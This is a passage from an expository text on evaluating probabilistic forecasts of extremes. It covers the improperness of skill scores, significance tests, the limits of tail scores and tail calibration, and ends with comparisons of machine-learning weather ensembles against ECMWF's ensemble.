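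Two remedies have been proposed for skill scores that pool cases with different base rates. One is to calculate skill separately for groups of cases with similar base rates, and to average the results if a single number is needed. The other is to define the event by a local quantile, which gives every station the same base rate. The second remedy works for the Brier score but only partly for the twCRPS, which is still larger at stations with more variable temperatures. It also changes the event being forecast, which matters to users who care about a fixed temperature.

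Averaging skill scores over stations gives the hill station as much influence as the valley station, but it also makes the average sensitive to stations whose benchmark score is close to zero. Grouping similar stations first, as Hamill and Juras did with rainfall, is a reasonable compromise. They also recommend the easy check of scoring the climatological forecasts with the same procedure and confirming that their skill is zero.

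### Why skill scores are improper

The Brier score and the twCRPS are proper, but a skill score based on them generally isn't, because it divides by the benchmark's score, which depends on the outcome.

The effect is strongest if the evaluator calculates a skill for each case and then averages. Suppose the benchmark probability is 0.05 and a forecaster correctly believes that the probability of an exceedance is 0.1. The benchmark's penalty is 0.95² = 0.9025 if the threshold is exceeded and 0.05² = 0.0025 if it is not. For a report p, the expected skill is

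1 − [0.1(1 − p)²/0.9025 + 0.9p²/0.0025]

The penalty for a false alarm is divided by 0.0025 and the penalty for a missed event by 0.9025, so a false alarm counts 361 times as much. The expected skill is highest at p = 0.0003:

| Report | Expected skill, averaged over cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (honest) | −2.69 |
| 0.05 (same as the benchmark) | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 0.89 |

The forecaster who knows the true probability looks far worse than the benchmark, and one who practically rules out the event looks excellent. Dividing by the benchmark's penalty is the same as multiplying by a weight that depends on the outcome, so the theorem of Gneiting and Ranjan applies. Here the weight favours the ordinary days and rewards forecasters for understating the risk. For a benchmark probability c and a belief π, the best report is

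p = πc² / (πc² + (1 − π)(1 − c)²)

This equals π only if π is 0 or 1 or c is one half. For rare events, c is small and the distortion is severe.

Taking the ratio of the mean scores over all the cases weakens the incentive to hedge, which means reporting a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes, because one outcome has only a small effect on the benchmark's mean. Murphy (1973) found that averaging skill over single forecasts could encourage considerable hedging. A skill score for the whole collection generally encouraged only modest hedging, which shrank as the collection grew. Murphy considered the collective score approximately strictly proper for 100 or more forecasts.

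For rare events, the number of exceedances matters more than the number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes in a 10% chance of exceedance on one day and knows that the other 99 days contain exactly two exceedances. If the evaluator uses the sample climatology as the benchmark, the benchmark's score will be 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 if the threshold is exceeded on the remaining day and 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 if it isn't. An exceedance makes the benchmark easier to beat, so the penalty for missing it counts for less, and the forecaster's best report is 7% instead of 10%. With 20 exceedances among 999 other days, the best report is 9.6%. In 100 independent cases with π = 0.02, there is also a 13% chance that no exceedance occurs, which leaves the skill undefined.

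How the evaluator calculates the benchmark determines whether the improperness disappears entirely. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score stays proper if π comes from other data and the denominator is the constant π(1 − π), since dividing by a constant does not affect propriety. If the denominator is instead the score that a historical climatology or a rival system actually received on the cases, the denominator again depends on the outcomes, and the skill score is proper only in the limit of many cases. Simon Mason argued in 2004 that the Brier skill score with a sample climatology is proper, but Gneiting and Raftery, and later Jolliffe and Stephenson, reject that claim.

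A skill score is also biased because it is a ratio. Wheatcroft compares the mean squared errors over N cases of two forecasters whose errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large. Their true skill relative to each other is 0, but the expected skill score is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten cases and −0.02 for 100. Whichever forecaster is the benchmark, the other looks worse on average. In a simulation with probability forecasts, the Brier skill score was also biased, while the difference between the two mean scores showed no apparent bias.

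Evaluators should therefore compute the mean score of each method and of the benchmark over many cases, and only then take the ratio. They should rank the methods by their mean scores. If all methods are scored on the same cases against the same benchmark, skill scores give the same ranking, because a lower mean score gives a higher skill score.

Averaging skill scores computed separately for each station can reverse the ranking given by the mean Brier score. Suppose method A has skill 0.30 in the valley and 0 on the hill, and method B has 0.10 in the valley and 0.40 on the hill. B has the higher average skill (0.25 against 0.15), but A has the better mean Brier score (0.032 against 0.041, where lower is better) because the valley has fifty times as many exceedances. An evaluator who thinks the hill station should count equally can fix a weight for each station before seeing the outcomes,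 which keeps the score proper.

Wheatcroft would report the difference between mean scores, in their original units, instead of the ratio. Publishing the benchmark's mean score next to the skill lets readers calculate that difference themselves. A twCRPS skill of 0.25 is an improvement of 0.085 °C per day against a benchmark of 0.34 °C, but only 0.001 °C against a benchmark of 0.004 °C, which a few days could have produced.

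## Sampling uncertainty and the limits of tail scores

A handful of unusual days can decide a comparison of mean scores, so the evaluator has to judge how much of a lead could be luck. The usual method is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each case, take the difference between the two methods' penalties on the same outcome:

dᵢ = S(Fᵢ, yᵢ) − S(Gᵢ, yᵢ)

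The test statistic is

DM = √n · d̄ / σ̂

where d̄ is the mean of the n differences and σ̂² estimates their variance, including any dependence between cases. If the two methods have the same expected score and n is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A value below −1.96 therefore favours F at the 5% level, and a value above 1.96 favours G.

In the invented record of 100 summer days, the ensemble had a mean Brier score of 0.112 and a constant forecast of 0.2 had 0.16, so d̄ = −0.048. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.220, which gives DM = −2.18. If the days were independent, the ensemble's advantage would be statistically significant. Pairing the penalties matters because both methods are scored on the same easy and difficult days. Treating the two mean scores as independent would give only −1.51.

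### Dependence in time and space

Hot days come in runs, and a method that misjudges a heatwave on Monday will probably misjudge it on Tuesday. Consecutive differences then resemble each other, and 100 days hold less information than 100 independent cases. Lerch and colleagues describe two ways to allow for this. For forecasts k days ahead, one can use

σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₖ₋₁)

where γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart. The reasoning is that the errors of an ideal forecast k days ahead are related only if they lie fewer than k days apart. Alternatively, one can include every lag up to J, the largest whole number not above the fourth root of n, and give lag j a weight of 1 − j/J. This version tends to produce larger variances and more cautious tests.

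Suppose the differences in the invented record have a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next and none beyond that. For forecasts two days ahead, the first formula raises the variance by 60% and gives a DM of −1.72, while the weighted version gives −1.84. With either formula, the ensemble's lead is no longer significant at the 5% level.

Stations depend on each other too. If the differences at N stations on the same day have pairwise correlation ρ, their mean is only as precise as the mean of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent stations. With 100 stations and ρ = 0.2, that is about five. A simple remedy is to average the differences over all stations each day and run the test on the series of daily averages.

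Block resampling avoids the variance formulas. The evaluator cuts the record into blocks of consecutive days, draws the same number of blocks with replacement, and recalculates the mean difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms an interval for the difference. Each block includes all stations and every forecast made for its days, whatever the lead time. Blocks should be longer than a typical heatwave, but longer blocks leave fewer to draw from.

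For a skill score, the evaluator calculates both mean scores from the same resampled blocks and only then takes the ratio. If the benchmark is the sample climatology, its base rate has to be recalculated each time. When the cases are independent and numerous, a formula gives much the same answer:

standard error of the skill ≈ s / (√n · B)

Here B is the benchmark's mean score, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the forecast's penalty and (1 − skill) times the benchmark's penalty. In the invented record, the skill is 0.30, s is 0.186 and B is 0.16, so the standard error is 0.117 and the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.53, a very wide range for a summer with 20 exceedances.

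Resampling cannot supply events that the record lacks. If all the exceedances fell in one of 20 blocks, 36% of the resampled records would contain none, and the skill would often be undefined or meaningless. No method of calculating intervals can make up for a lack of events, as with the 28 cases in 2022 that lay two standard deviations above the old heat record.

### Whether weighting makes a sharper test

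Raising the threshold leaves less information for telling forecasts apart. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation of 100,000 independent cases in which the outcome followed an exponential distribution whose mean varied from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean and another always forecast the long-run distribution. On the twCRPS, the Diebold-Mariano statistic favouring the better-informed forecaster was 44.7 with the threshold at the 87.5th percentile and 21.7 at the 97.5th. Since the statistic grows with the square root of the number of cases, it would reach 1.96 on average with about 190 cases at the lower threshold and about 820 at the higher one.

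Lerch and colleagues tested whether a weighted score picks out a better tail forecast more readily than an unweighted one. The outcomes came from a standard normal distribution. One forecaster reported that distribution, and the other reported a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, which has fatter tails. The weighted scores counted only thresholds in the lower tail. Lerch and colleagues chose the number of cases so that five outcomes on average fell in that tail, giving 100 cases for a 5% tail, 500 for a 1% tail and 5,000 for a 0.1% tail.

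Diks and colleagues had used the same design, and their tests on weighted scores grew more powerful as the threshold became more extreme. But the sample size also grew, which increases the power of any test. When Lerch and colleagues added tests on unweighted scores with the same sample sizes, the test based on the unweighted logarithmic score was competitive. In one-sided tests with thresholds far out in the tail, it was much more powerful than the tests based on weighted scores.

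A 1933 theorem by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson explains part of this. The most powerful test for deciding which of two fully specified distributions produced a sample uses the sum of the log ratios of their densities at the observed values. That sum is the sample size times the difference between the two mean logarithmic scores. A Diebold-Mariano test on the logarithmic score is therefore based on the most powerful statistic, although it must estimate the rejection cutoff.

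The theorem makes sense because outcomes outside the tail are also evidence. The rescaled Student t distribution has a higher density at the centre than the normal distribution, 0.49 against 0.40, so every outcome near the centre helps to distinguish them. In the 1% tail, 500 cases yield an average of five outcomes under the normal distribution and about 7.5 under the Student t. It is hard to tell the two apart from counts that small. For some moderate thresholds, tests based on the twCRPS and the conditional likelihood appeared to exceed the theoretical optimum, but only because they rejected true null hypotheses more than 5% of the time.

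The explanation is partial because it assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. Lerch and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, designed to favour weighting, in which both forecasts were wrong and differed only above zero. They used a normal distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution that matches the normal below zero and follows a Student t with four degrees of freedom above it, and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture is always the better of the two forecasts because, under any proper score, mixing the truth into a wrong forecast cannot worsen its expected score. Each test had 100 cases.

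| Outcomes drawn from | Forecasts compared | Tests on the twCRPS and censored likelihood as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mixture and heavy-tailed | Chose the mixture more often |
| Heavy-tailed | Mixture and normal | Chose the mixture less and less often, and wrongly chose the normal more often |

The failure in the lower row occurs because the scores favor the lighter tail when no outcome exceeds the threshold. They then depend only on how much probability each forecast put above it. In this experiment, the heavy-tailed distribution exceeds 4 with probability 0.008, while the mixture assigns this event a probability of 0.004 and the normal 0.00003. About 44% of samples of 100 contain no outcome above 4, and in all of them the normal forecast has the better tail score. The score difference is the same for all 100 outcomes in such a sample, so its estimated variance is zero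 and the evidence for the wrong forecast looks overwhelming. Lerch and colleagues suspect that the same preference for light tails produced the good results in the upper row.

If two forecasts agree at every threshold below t, the differences in their CRPS and in their twCRPS are identical in every case, so tests on the two scores give the same result. Weighting can help only when the forecasts also disagree below t. Those disagreements add noise to a test on the CRPS and may favour the forecast with the worse tail. Even then, the weighted test may have less power. In the comparison of models for US inflation and economic growth, p-values were generally larger for tests on the twCRPS than for tests on the CRPS. An evaluator should choose a tail score because the tail matters to users, not to reach significance sooner.

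### Why no proper score separates tail indices

More data can settle a comparison between two given forecasts, but all proper scores share a limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, summarizes a heavy tail by its tail index γ. The probability of exceeding a high level x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−1/γ), so with γ = 0.5, doubling the level divides the probability by about four. An exponential tail falls faster than any power of x and has an index of 0.

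To prove that a wrong tail can score almost as well as the true one under any weighted CRPS, Taillardat and colleagues keep the true distribution G up to a very high value u and replace everything above u with a different, lighter tail. The expected score then changes by at most

2 (1 − G(u))² · E[W(Y) − W(u) | Y > u]

where W is the antiderivative of the weight. The exceedance probability enters squared, so the bound shrinks towards zero as u rises, even though the new tail may be of a completely different kind.

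Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to every proper score with finite expected values. They mix a small share λ of a heavy-tailed distribution H into the true distribution G:

F = λH + (1 − λ)G

However small λ is, the H part eventually dominates, because its tail falls more slowly. The tail index of F is therefore the index of H, and it jumps there as soon as λ is above zero. The expected score makes no such jump. Write S(F; G) for the expected score of reporting F when the truth is G. Averaging over the mixture gives

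S(F; F) = (1 − λ) S(F; G) + λ S(F; H)

Because the score is proper, S(F; F) is at most S(G; F), which equals (1 − λ)S(G; G) + λS(G; H). For the same reason, S(F; H) is at least S(H; H). Combining these facts gives

S(F; G) − S(G; G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · [S(G; H) − S(H; H)]

The bracket is a fixed number, so the penalty for the wrong tail index can be as small as one likes.

For example, suppose the rainfall on wet days at a station follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm. A forecaster mixes in 1% of a distribution with the same mean that exceeds x mm with probability (1 + x/10)^(−2), so its tail index is 0.5:

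| Rainfall | True probability of more | Forecast probability of more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 0.0067 | 0.0069 | 1.03 |
| 100 mm | 0.000045 | 0.00013 | 2.8 |
| 150 mm | 0.0000003 | 0.000039 | 130 |

The expected CRPS is 5 mm for the true distribution and 0.000026 mm higher for the mixture. Restricting the score to thresholds above 50 mm increases the relative gap, but only to 0.002% of the score.

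Asking forecasters to state the tail index directly doesn't help either. Suppose some penalty always had its lowest expected value at the true index. For the mixture, the heavy index would then need a lower expected penalty than the light index for every λ above zero, and a higher one at λ = 0. But the difference between the two expected penalties is linear in λ, so it would be zero at some λ above zero, which is a contradiction. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, asking for any finite number of additional quantities doesn't solve the problem. The variance, by contrast, can be calculated from the mean and the mean of the square, which scores can elicit.

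### What this means at a finite threshold

Evaluators can still rank forecasts of a threshold exceedance, because the probability of exceeding a finite threshold such as 100 mm is not a limit at infinity. With enough data, the Brier score at that threshold and the twCRPS above it will both favour the true distribution.

Tail scores are limited by the amount of data. In the rainfall example, the forecast probability of exceeding 100 mm is almost three times too high, but the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the Brier score would reach 1.96 on average only after about 100,000 wet days, of which fewer than five would be expected to exceed 100 mm. At 50 mm, where exceedances are common enough to check, the two forecasts are practically the same. A good tail score is therefore evidence about levels that the outcomes have passed many times, but it gives little support to the forecast at much higher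 levels. A forecaster who extrapolates to those levels has to justify the tail by other means.

Two forecasts that err in opposite directions can also have the same expected score, even without a subtle mixture. Taillardat and colleagues derived the expected CRPS when both the outcome and the forecast follow a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold. If the outcome has a scale of 1 and a tail index of 0.1, then by their formula a forecaster who halves both parameters has an expected CRPS of 0.68, and so does one who multiplies both by about 1.63. The outcome has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 10, but the first forecaster puts the level with that chance of being exceeded at about 4, and the second puts it at about 21.

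### Attempts to get around the limit

Taillardat and colleagues proposed looking at the whole distribution of CRPS values instead of their mean. When the outcome is very large, the CRPS of a climatological forecast has almost the same distribution as the outcome itself, but the CRPS of an informative forecast does not. Their index therefore measures how far the CRPS values on extreme days depart from the Pareto distribution that climatology would produce, and it runs from 0 for climatology towards 1. On rainfall forecasts for France, the index was higher for methods with a special treatment of heavy rain. But in a simulation, a forecaster who exaggerated every forecast had the highest index, and the team had to rule that forecaster out separately for poor calibration. Because the index uses only extreme outcomes, it is safe only for forecasts that have already passed a calibration check.

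In a more recent proposal, *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) divide each of the k largest outcomes by the (k+1)th largest and score the ratios. If the outcomes have a heavy tail with index γ, the ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, so a ratio exceeds x with probability of about x^(−1/γ). The evaluator uses an ordinary proper score to compare the ratios with the Pareto distribution implied by each model's tail index. As the sample size n grows, k also grows, but more slowly, so the threshold keeps moving outwards. The mixing argument no longer applies, because models with different tail indices imply clearly different Pareto distributions.

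With the logarithmic score, the penalty for a tail index γ is ln γ + (1 + 1/γ)m, where m is the mean logarithm of the ratios. Suppose the five largest insurance claims are 800, 400, 300, 250 and 200 (in thousands of dollars). Dividing the first four by the fifth gives ratios of 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.25, so m is 0.677. The penalty is 1.34 for an index of 0.5, 1.35 for an index of 1 and 1.53 for an index of 1.5. The penalty is lowest when γ equals m, a value known as the Hill estimator.

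The method needs a lot of data. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated heavy-tailed samples with a true index of 1 and used the score to select among 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 outcomes, there was no clear tendency to select the true index. With 100,000, the selection was right in every run for one family of distributions, but for another it was reliable only when k was a small share of the sample. When they ranked candidate indices for 1,340 American car-injury claims, 0.8 and 1 scored almost the same. This is a problem for an insurer because a claim distribution with an index of 1 has an infinite mean, while one with an index of 0.8 has a finite mean.

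The proposal also assesses less than the twCRPS does, because the ratios contain no information about how often the threshold is passed. A model that forecasts twice as many extremes can therefore receive the same score. The theory assumes that all outcomes come from one distribution, which suits a portfolio of claims better than a weather forecast that changes every day. However, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger found similar results in simulations where the scale of the outcomes varied.

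### Tail calibration

Even a clear win on a tail score does not show that the stated probabilities are right. At the station that exceeded its threshold on 200 of 10,000 days, a forecaster who gave 0.5 on 755 days, including every exceedance, and 0 on the others would have a mean Brier score of 0.0189, which beats climatology's 0.0196. But exceedances occurred on only 26.5% of the days given 0.5. The forecaster wins because the gain from sorting the days well outweighs the penalty for stating nearly double the actual risk on those days.

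Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a check for the tail alone. It combines two quantities for a high threshold t. The occurrence ratio is the number of exceedances divided by the sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities, and it should be close to 1. For severity, each exceedance y gets the value

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

This is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and y. If the forecasts describe the size of the exceedances correctly, the z values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if

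P(z ≤ u and Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → u for every u between 0 and 1

as t rises towards the highest possible outcome. To check this on data, the evaluator counts the exceedances with z at or below u, divides by the sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities, and plots the result against u. The points should lie on the diagonal.

Suppose the forecast probabilities for a season add up to 10 exceedances but 15 occur, and only 3 of them have z at or below 0.5. The plotted value at u = 1 is 1.5, so exceedances were more frequent than forecast. At u = 0.5 it is 0.3. Half of the 15 exceedances should have had z values that low, but only 3 did, so they were also more severe than forecast. The z values use only the extreme days, but an honest forecaster still passes because the formula also rescales the forecast to those days.

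Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. The usual check is whether the values F(y) are uniform on [0, 1]. If outcomes are uniform on [0, 1] and a forecaster picks at random, with equal probability, between a uniform forecast on [0, 2] and one on [−1, 1], the values F(y) are uniform. But the forecaster gives outcomes above 0.9 a probability of either 0.55 or 0.05, which averages 0.30, when the true probability is 0.10. Tail calibration does not imply skill either. Climatology is tail-calibrated because its tail matches the long-run distribution of outcomes.

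Allen and colleagues applied the check to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected the ECMWF ensemble statistically with either a logistic distribution or a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which allows heavier tails. The logistic version had the better mean CRPS by about 1%, but its tail was badly miscalibrated at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm. The GEV version was calibrated both overall and in the tail. Choosing between them by CRPS would therefore have selected the worse version for heavy rain warnings. The raw ensemble was also miscalibrated in the tail, increasingly so at higher thresholds.

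The tail calibration check is limited by the same shortage of data as the scores. Tail calibration is defined in the limit as the threshold increases, but only about 400 cases exceed 15 mm, which is roughly the 99.5th percentile of the rainfall. A higher threshold would be closer to the definition but would leave fewer cases to judge by.

### Training on the tail score

Forecasters can use a tail score to fit a model as well as to rank forecasts. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, did this for wind at 124 British stations. They converted two-day-ahead forecasts from an 18-member Met Office ensemble into a truncated normal or truncated logistic distribution whose centre and spread depended on the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. Forecasters usually choose the coefficients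 by minimizing the mean CRPS on past data. Wessel and colleagues instead minimized the mean twCRPS above each station's 80th or 90th percentile, and tested the models on later forecasts.

They also trained a model on an improper score, the CRPS multiplied by a weight that rises with the observed wind. On days when the wind exceeded the 90th percentile, this model's CRPS was 26% better than that of the conventionally trained one. Over all days, its Brier score at that threshold was 18% worse, because it forecast strong winds far too often. The forecaster's dilemma therefore affects how models are trained as well as how they are ranked.

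Training on the twCRPS improved the twCRPS on the test data by about 0.8% on average for the 80th percentile and 1.3% for the 90th, but it made forecasts of ordinary winds worse. With the 90th percentile, the CRPS worsened by 3.6% for the normal model and 2.9% for the logistic one, and groups of stations with larger gains in the tail tended to have larger losses overall. If a distribution has the wrong shape, adjusting only its centre and spread cannot make it match both the middle and the tail of the outcomes, so improving the fit in one part worsens it in the other.

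For the normal model, minimizing the CRPS plus 20 times the twCRPS kept nearly all of the gain in the tail and cut the overall loss to 1.6%. This sum is itself a twCRPS, with a weight of 1 below the threshold and 21 above it, so it is proper.

The gains also depended on the amount of training data. Wessel and colleagues drew 50 random sets of stations for each set size and found a consistent improvement only when the sets were large enough. Training on a single station brought little benefit, and improvement at the 90th percentile required more stations than at the 80th.

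Tail calibration improved in this study, especially at thresholds above the one used in training, but the size of the gain in twCRPS was a poor guide to the gain in calibration. Calibration generally improved even for small sets of stations, where the twCRPS did not improve, and in the windiest group of stations, where the twCRPS hardly improved.

Training on the twCRPS also does not guarantee that a model's tail will be calibrated. Suppose the true tail follows a power law, as heavy rain may, and the model uses a logistic distribution, whose tail is exponential. For any coefficients, the true exceedance probability falls more slowly than the forecast probability as the threshold rises, so the occurrence ratio grows without limit. Training can match the two probabilities near the threshold used in the twCRPS, where most of the score comes from, but matching them further out requires a distribution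 with a different kind of tail.

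## What the scores have shown on real forecasts

### Inflation and growth

Gneiting and Ranjan tried their weighted scores on the Bank of England's density forecasts of UK inflation. They plotted the penalty at each quantile level and at each threshold to show where in its range a forecast was strong or weak.

Lerch and colleagues asked whether a tail weight changes the ranking of rival models. They compared four models' forecasts of US inflation and economic growth over 106 quarters. Two models predicted each series from its own past, one with constant volatility and the other with changing volatility. The other two were joint versions that predicted growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, so the team gave the models only the data available at the time and scored the forecasts against the second published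 estimate.

The weight for growth was 1 below 0.1% a quarter and 0 above it. For inflation it was 1 above 0.98% a quarter and 0 below. About a tenth of the quarters fell in each tail. For growth, the mean scores were:

| Model | CRPS, 1 quarter ahead | twCRPS, 1 quarter ahead | CRPS, 4 quarters ahead | twCRPS, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, constant volatility | 0.330 | 0.062 | 0.359 | 0.068 |
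| Own past, changing volatility | 0.292 | 0.052 | 0.329 | 0.062 |
| Joint, constant volatility | 0.385 | 0.062 | 0.402 | 0.062 |
| Joint, changing volatility | 0.359 | 0.059 | 0.420 | 0.080 |

The same model ranked first in every column, but the ranking of the others changed. Four quarters ahead, the joint model with constant volatility had a CRPS 22% higher than the leader's but tied with it in the tail. Under a smooth weight, the joint model scored slightly better than the leader, at 0.054 against 0.055.

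For inflation one quarter ahead, the same model scored 14% better than the constant-volatility baseline on the CRPS and about 30% better on the twCRPS, but the tests were generally less conclusive for the twCRPS. So a larger percentage lead on a tail score can be weaker evidence than a smaller lead on the ordinary score.

Scoring only the high-inflation quarters put the baseline ahead of the overall leader and ranked the worst model first. One quarter ahead, the joint model with constant volatility had the worst CRPS and twCRPS of the four models over all quarters, but the best CRPS over the high-inflation quarters alone (0.203, against 0.236 for the overall leader).

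### Ensembles beyond the heat record

Weather studies have millions of cases, but few are extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four machine-learning ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. Two of them, ArchesWeatherGen and GenCast-mini (a reduced version of Google DeepMind's GenCast), generate their members from random noise. The other two, U-Cast and Google's WeatherNext 2, were trained on the fair CRPS. The first threshold was the highest or lowest ERA5 value for each place and month from 1979 to 2021, and the others were progressively further beyond it.

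The table gives the four models' range of twCRPS skill relative to ECMWF's ensemble. The second threshold is two local standard deviations beyond the record.

| Extreme and lead time | Skill at the record | Skill two standard deviations beyond | Exceedances at the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18.0 to 34.4% | 55.1 to 61.7% | 5,129 and 28 |
| Heat, 10 days | 1.9 to 10.1% | 26.0 to 45.8% | 5,129 and 28 |
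| Cold, 2 days | 33.7 to 40.6% | 20.0 to 41.5% | 1,665 and 203 |

Read quickly, the heat rows suggest that the machine-learning models get better as the heat gets more extreme. To see how much of the rise came from the benchmark, Van Velthoven and colleagues compared how often each ensemble forecast such heat with how often it occurred:

Q = (sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities) / (number of exceedances)

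Each case counts in proportion to its grid cell's area. Q is the inverse of the occurrence ratio in the tail calibration check, so a value above 1 means that the forecast probabilities were too high. At a lead time of two days and a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, Q was 8.31 for ECMWF's ensemble, 2.52 for GenCast-mini, 2.22 for U-Cast, 0.68 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.64 for ArchesWeatherGen.

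A benchmark with that fault is easy to beat. Suppose 28 exceedances occur and a benchmark gives a probability of 0.3 in 776 cases, including all 28, and zero elsewhere. Its probabilities add up to about 233, so Q is 8.3. Its Brier penalties add up to 28 × 0.49 + 748 × 0.09 = 81. A forecaster who gives such heat a probability of zero everywhere has penalties of 28, which is a skill of 0.65. None of the four models did this, but the example shows that a forecaster can have high skill this far into the tail without being able to predict the event.

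### Where the gain comes from

One can check this by splitting the mean score into two parts:

mean score = (sum of penalties on exceedances)/n + (sum of penalties on non-exceedances)/n

Both parts keep the total number of cases n in the denominator, so they add up to the proper score. For the invented record of 100 summer days, the split of the Brier score is:

| Forecast | Part from the 20 exceedance days | Part from the 80 other days | Mean Brier score |
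|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.0656 | 0.0464 | 0.1120 |
| Recalibrated (0.05, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.0744 | 0.0331 | 0.1075 |

Recalibration made the forecast better, but all the gain came from days without an exceedance. The gain is real, since false alarms cost money. The example also shows a weakness of Q. The original probabilities add up to 30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8 = 20, the number of exceedances, so Q is 1 even though the forecasts of 0 were too low and those of 0.4 too high.

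For heat forecasts two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a twCRPS skill of 20.8% at the record. About 99% of that gain came from non-exceedances, and when records occurred, its penalties were almost the same as those of ECMWF's ensemble. For the other three models, non-exceedances accounted for 54 to 58% of the gain. Switching to WeatherNext 2 would benefit a user who mostly fears false alarms but would do very little for one more worried about missing a record.

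Van Velthoven and colleagues also averaged the ordinary CRPS over the record cases alone. There WeatherNext 2 was 3.1% worse than ECMWF's ensemble, and 17.9% worse on the 28 cases two standard deviations beyond the record. Its high tail skill is therefore a poor guide to how it performed when records were broken. These figures don't prove that WeatherNext 2 is the worse forecaster of records, because scoring only the record cases favours an ensemble that forecasts extreme heat too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

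For cold, by contrast, all four models reduced the penalties on the 203 exceedances at the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record. WeatherNext 2 had a mean twCRPS of 0.379 °C on those cases, against 0.737 °C for ECMWF's ensemble, and this outweighed slightly higher penalties in the other cases. Its skill for cold was 41.5%, lower than its 60.9% for heat, but the cold result is better evidence that the model can forecast an extreme that actually happens.

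### Wind and the choice of reference data

For wind forecasts two days ahead, with the threshold at the record, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 had a better twCRPS than ECMWF's ensemble by 16 to 19%, while GenCast-mini's was 29% worse. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast each had an ordinary CRPS about 19% worse than the ensemble's, so their advantage was confined to strong winds. Ten days ahead, with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the ensemble. WeatherNext 2 had a twCRPS skill of −4.8% and forecast such winds more than five times as often as they occurred.

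All of these scores used ERA5 as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the evaluation using the starting fields of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast as the truth instead. For temperature two days ahead, the mean CRPS of ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini was 43 to 61% higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble, although all three had been better than the ensemble against ERA5. WeatherNext 2 was 31% better than the ensemble. Its developers had fine-tuned it on those starting fields and began its forecasts from them, while the other three models were trained on ERA5 and started from it. The study does not separate the effect of these data choices from other differences between the models, but the pattern suggests that each model has an advantage on the data it was built around.

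At the heat record itself, the three ERA5-based models generally lost to ECMWF's ensemble under the new reference. Further beyond the record they mostly regained the lead, so the rise in their skill with distance beyond the record is more robust than their lead at the record. Even that rise may be partly artificial, because both evaluations took their thresholds from ERA5, and ECMWF's forecasts follow a slightly different climate. Over tropical land, for example, the monthly maxima in ECMWF's starting fields are about one standard deviation cooler than in ERA5. A mismatch of that size moves the threshold by half the distance between the thresholds for the two skill columns in the table above.

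The comparison covers one year, on a grid with cells about 165 km wide at the equator. Van Velthoven and colleagues call it descriptive of that sample and advise caution about small differences.

### Single-valued forecasts turned into distributions

Many machine-learning weather models issue a single value instead of a distribution. Biegert and colleagues wanted to know how much a user could learn about extremes from such a value if the user knew what usually follows it. They converted each model's values into distributions with isotonic distributional regression and then computed the twCRPS.

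For each place, variable and lead time, the method sorts the year's 702 forecasts from lowest to highest. At each threshold, it assigns the forecasts the exceedance probabilities that minimize the mean Brier score, without letting a higher forecast get a lower probability. Where the outcomes break that order, it pools neighbouring forecasts and gives each the group's exceedance frequency. The probabilities at all thresholds form a full distribution for each forecast. Because the method minimizes the Brier score at every threshold, it also minimizes the twCRPS for any weight function.

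Five invented days show what the conversion does. The threshold is 40 °C:

| Observed (°C) | Model A (°C) | A's converted probability | Model B (°C) | B's converted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 34 | 0 | 42.5 | 0.67 |
| 39 | 36 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 0 |
| 41 | 35 | 0.5 | 41 | 0.67 |
| 42 | 37 | 1 | 42 | 0.67 |
| 43 | 38 | 1 | 43 | 1 |

Model A never forecasts 40 °C and is 5 or 6 °C too cold on each of the three hot days. Model B gets all three exactly right but also forecasts 42.5 °C for a day that reached only 36 °C. After conversion, A has a mean Brier score of 0.10 and B has 0.13. Model A ranks the days more usefully, and a forecaster who knew its cold bias could give better warnings with it.

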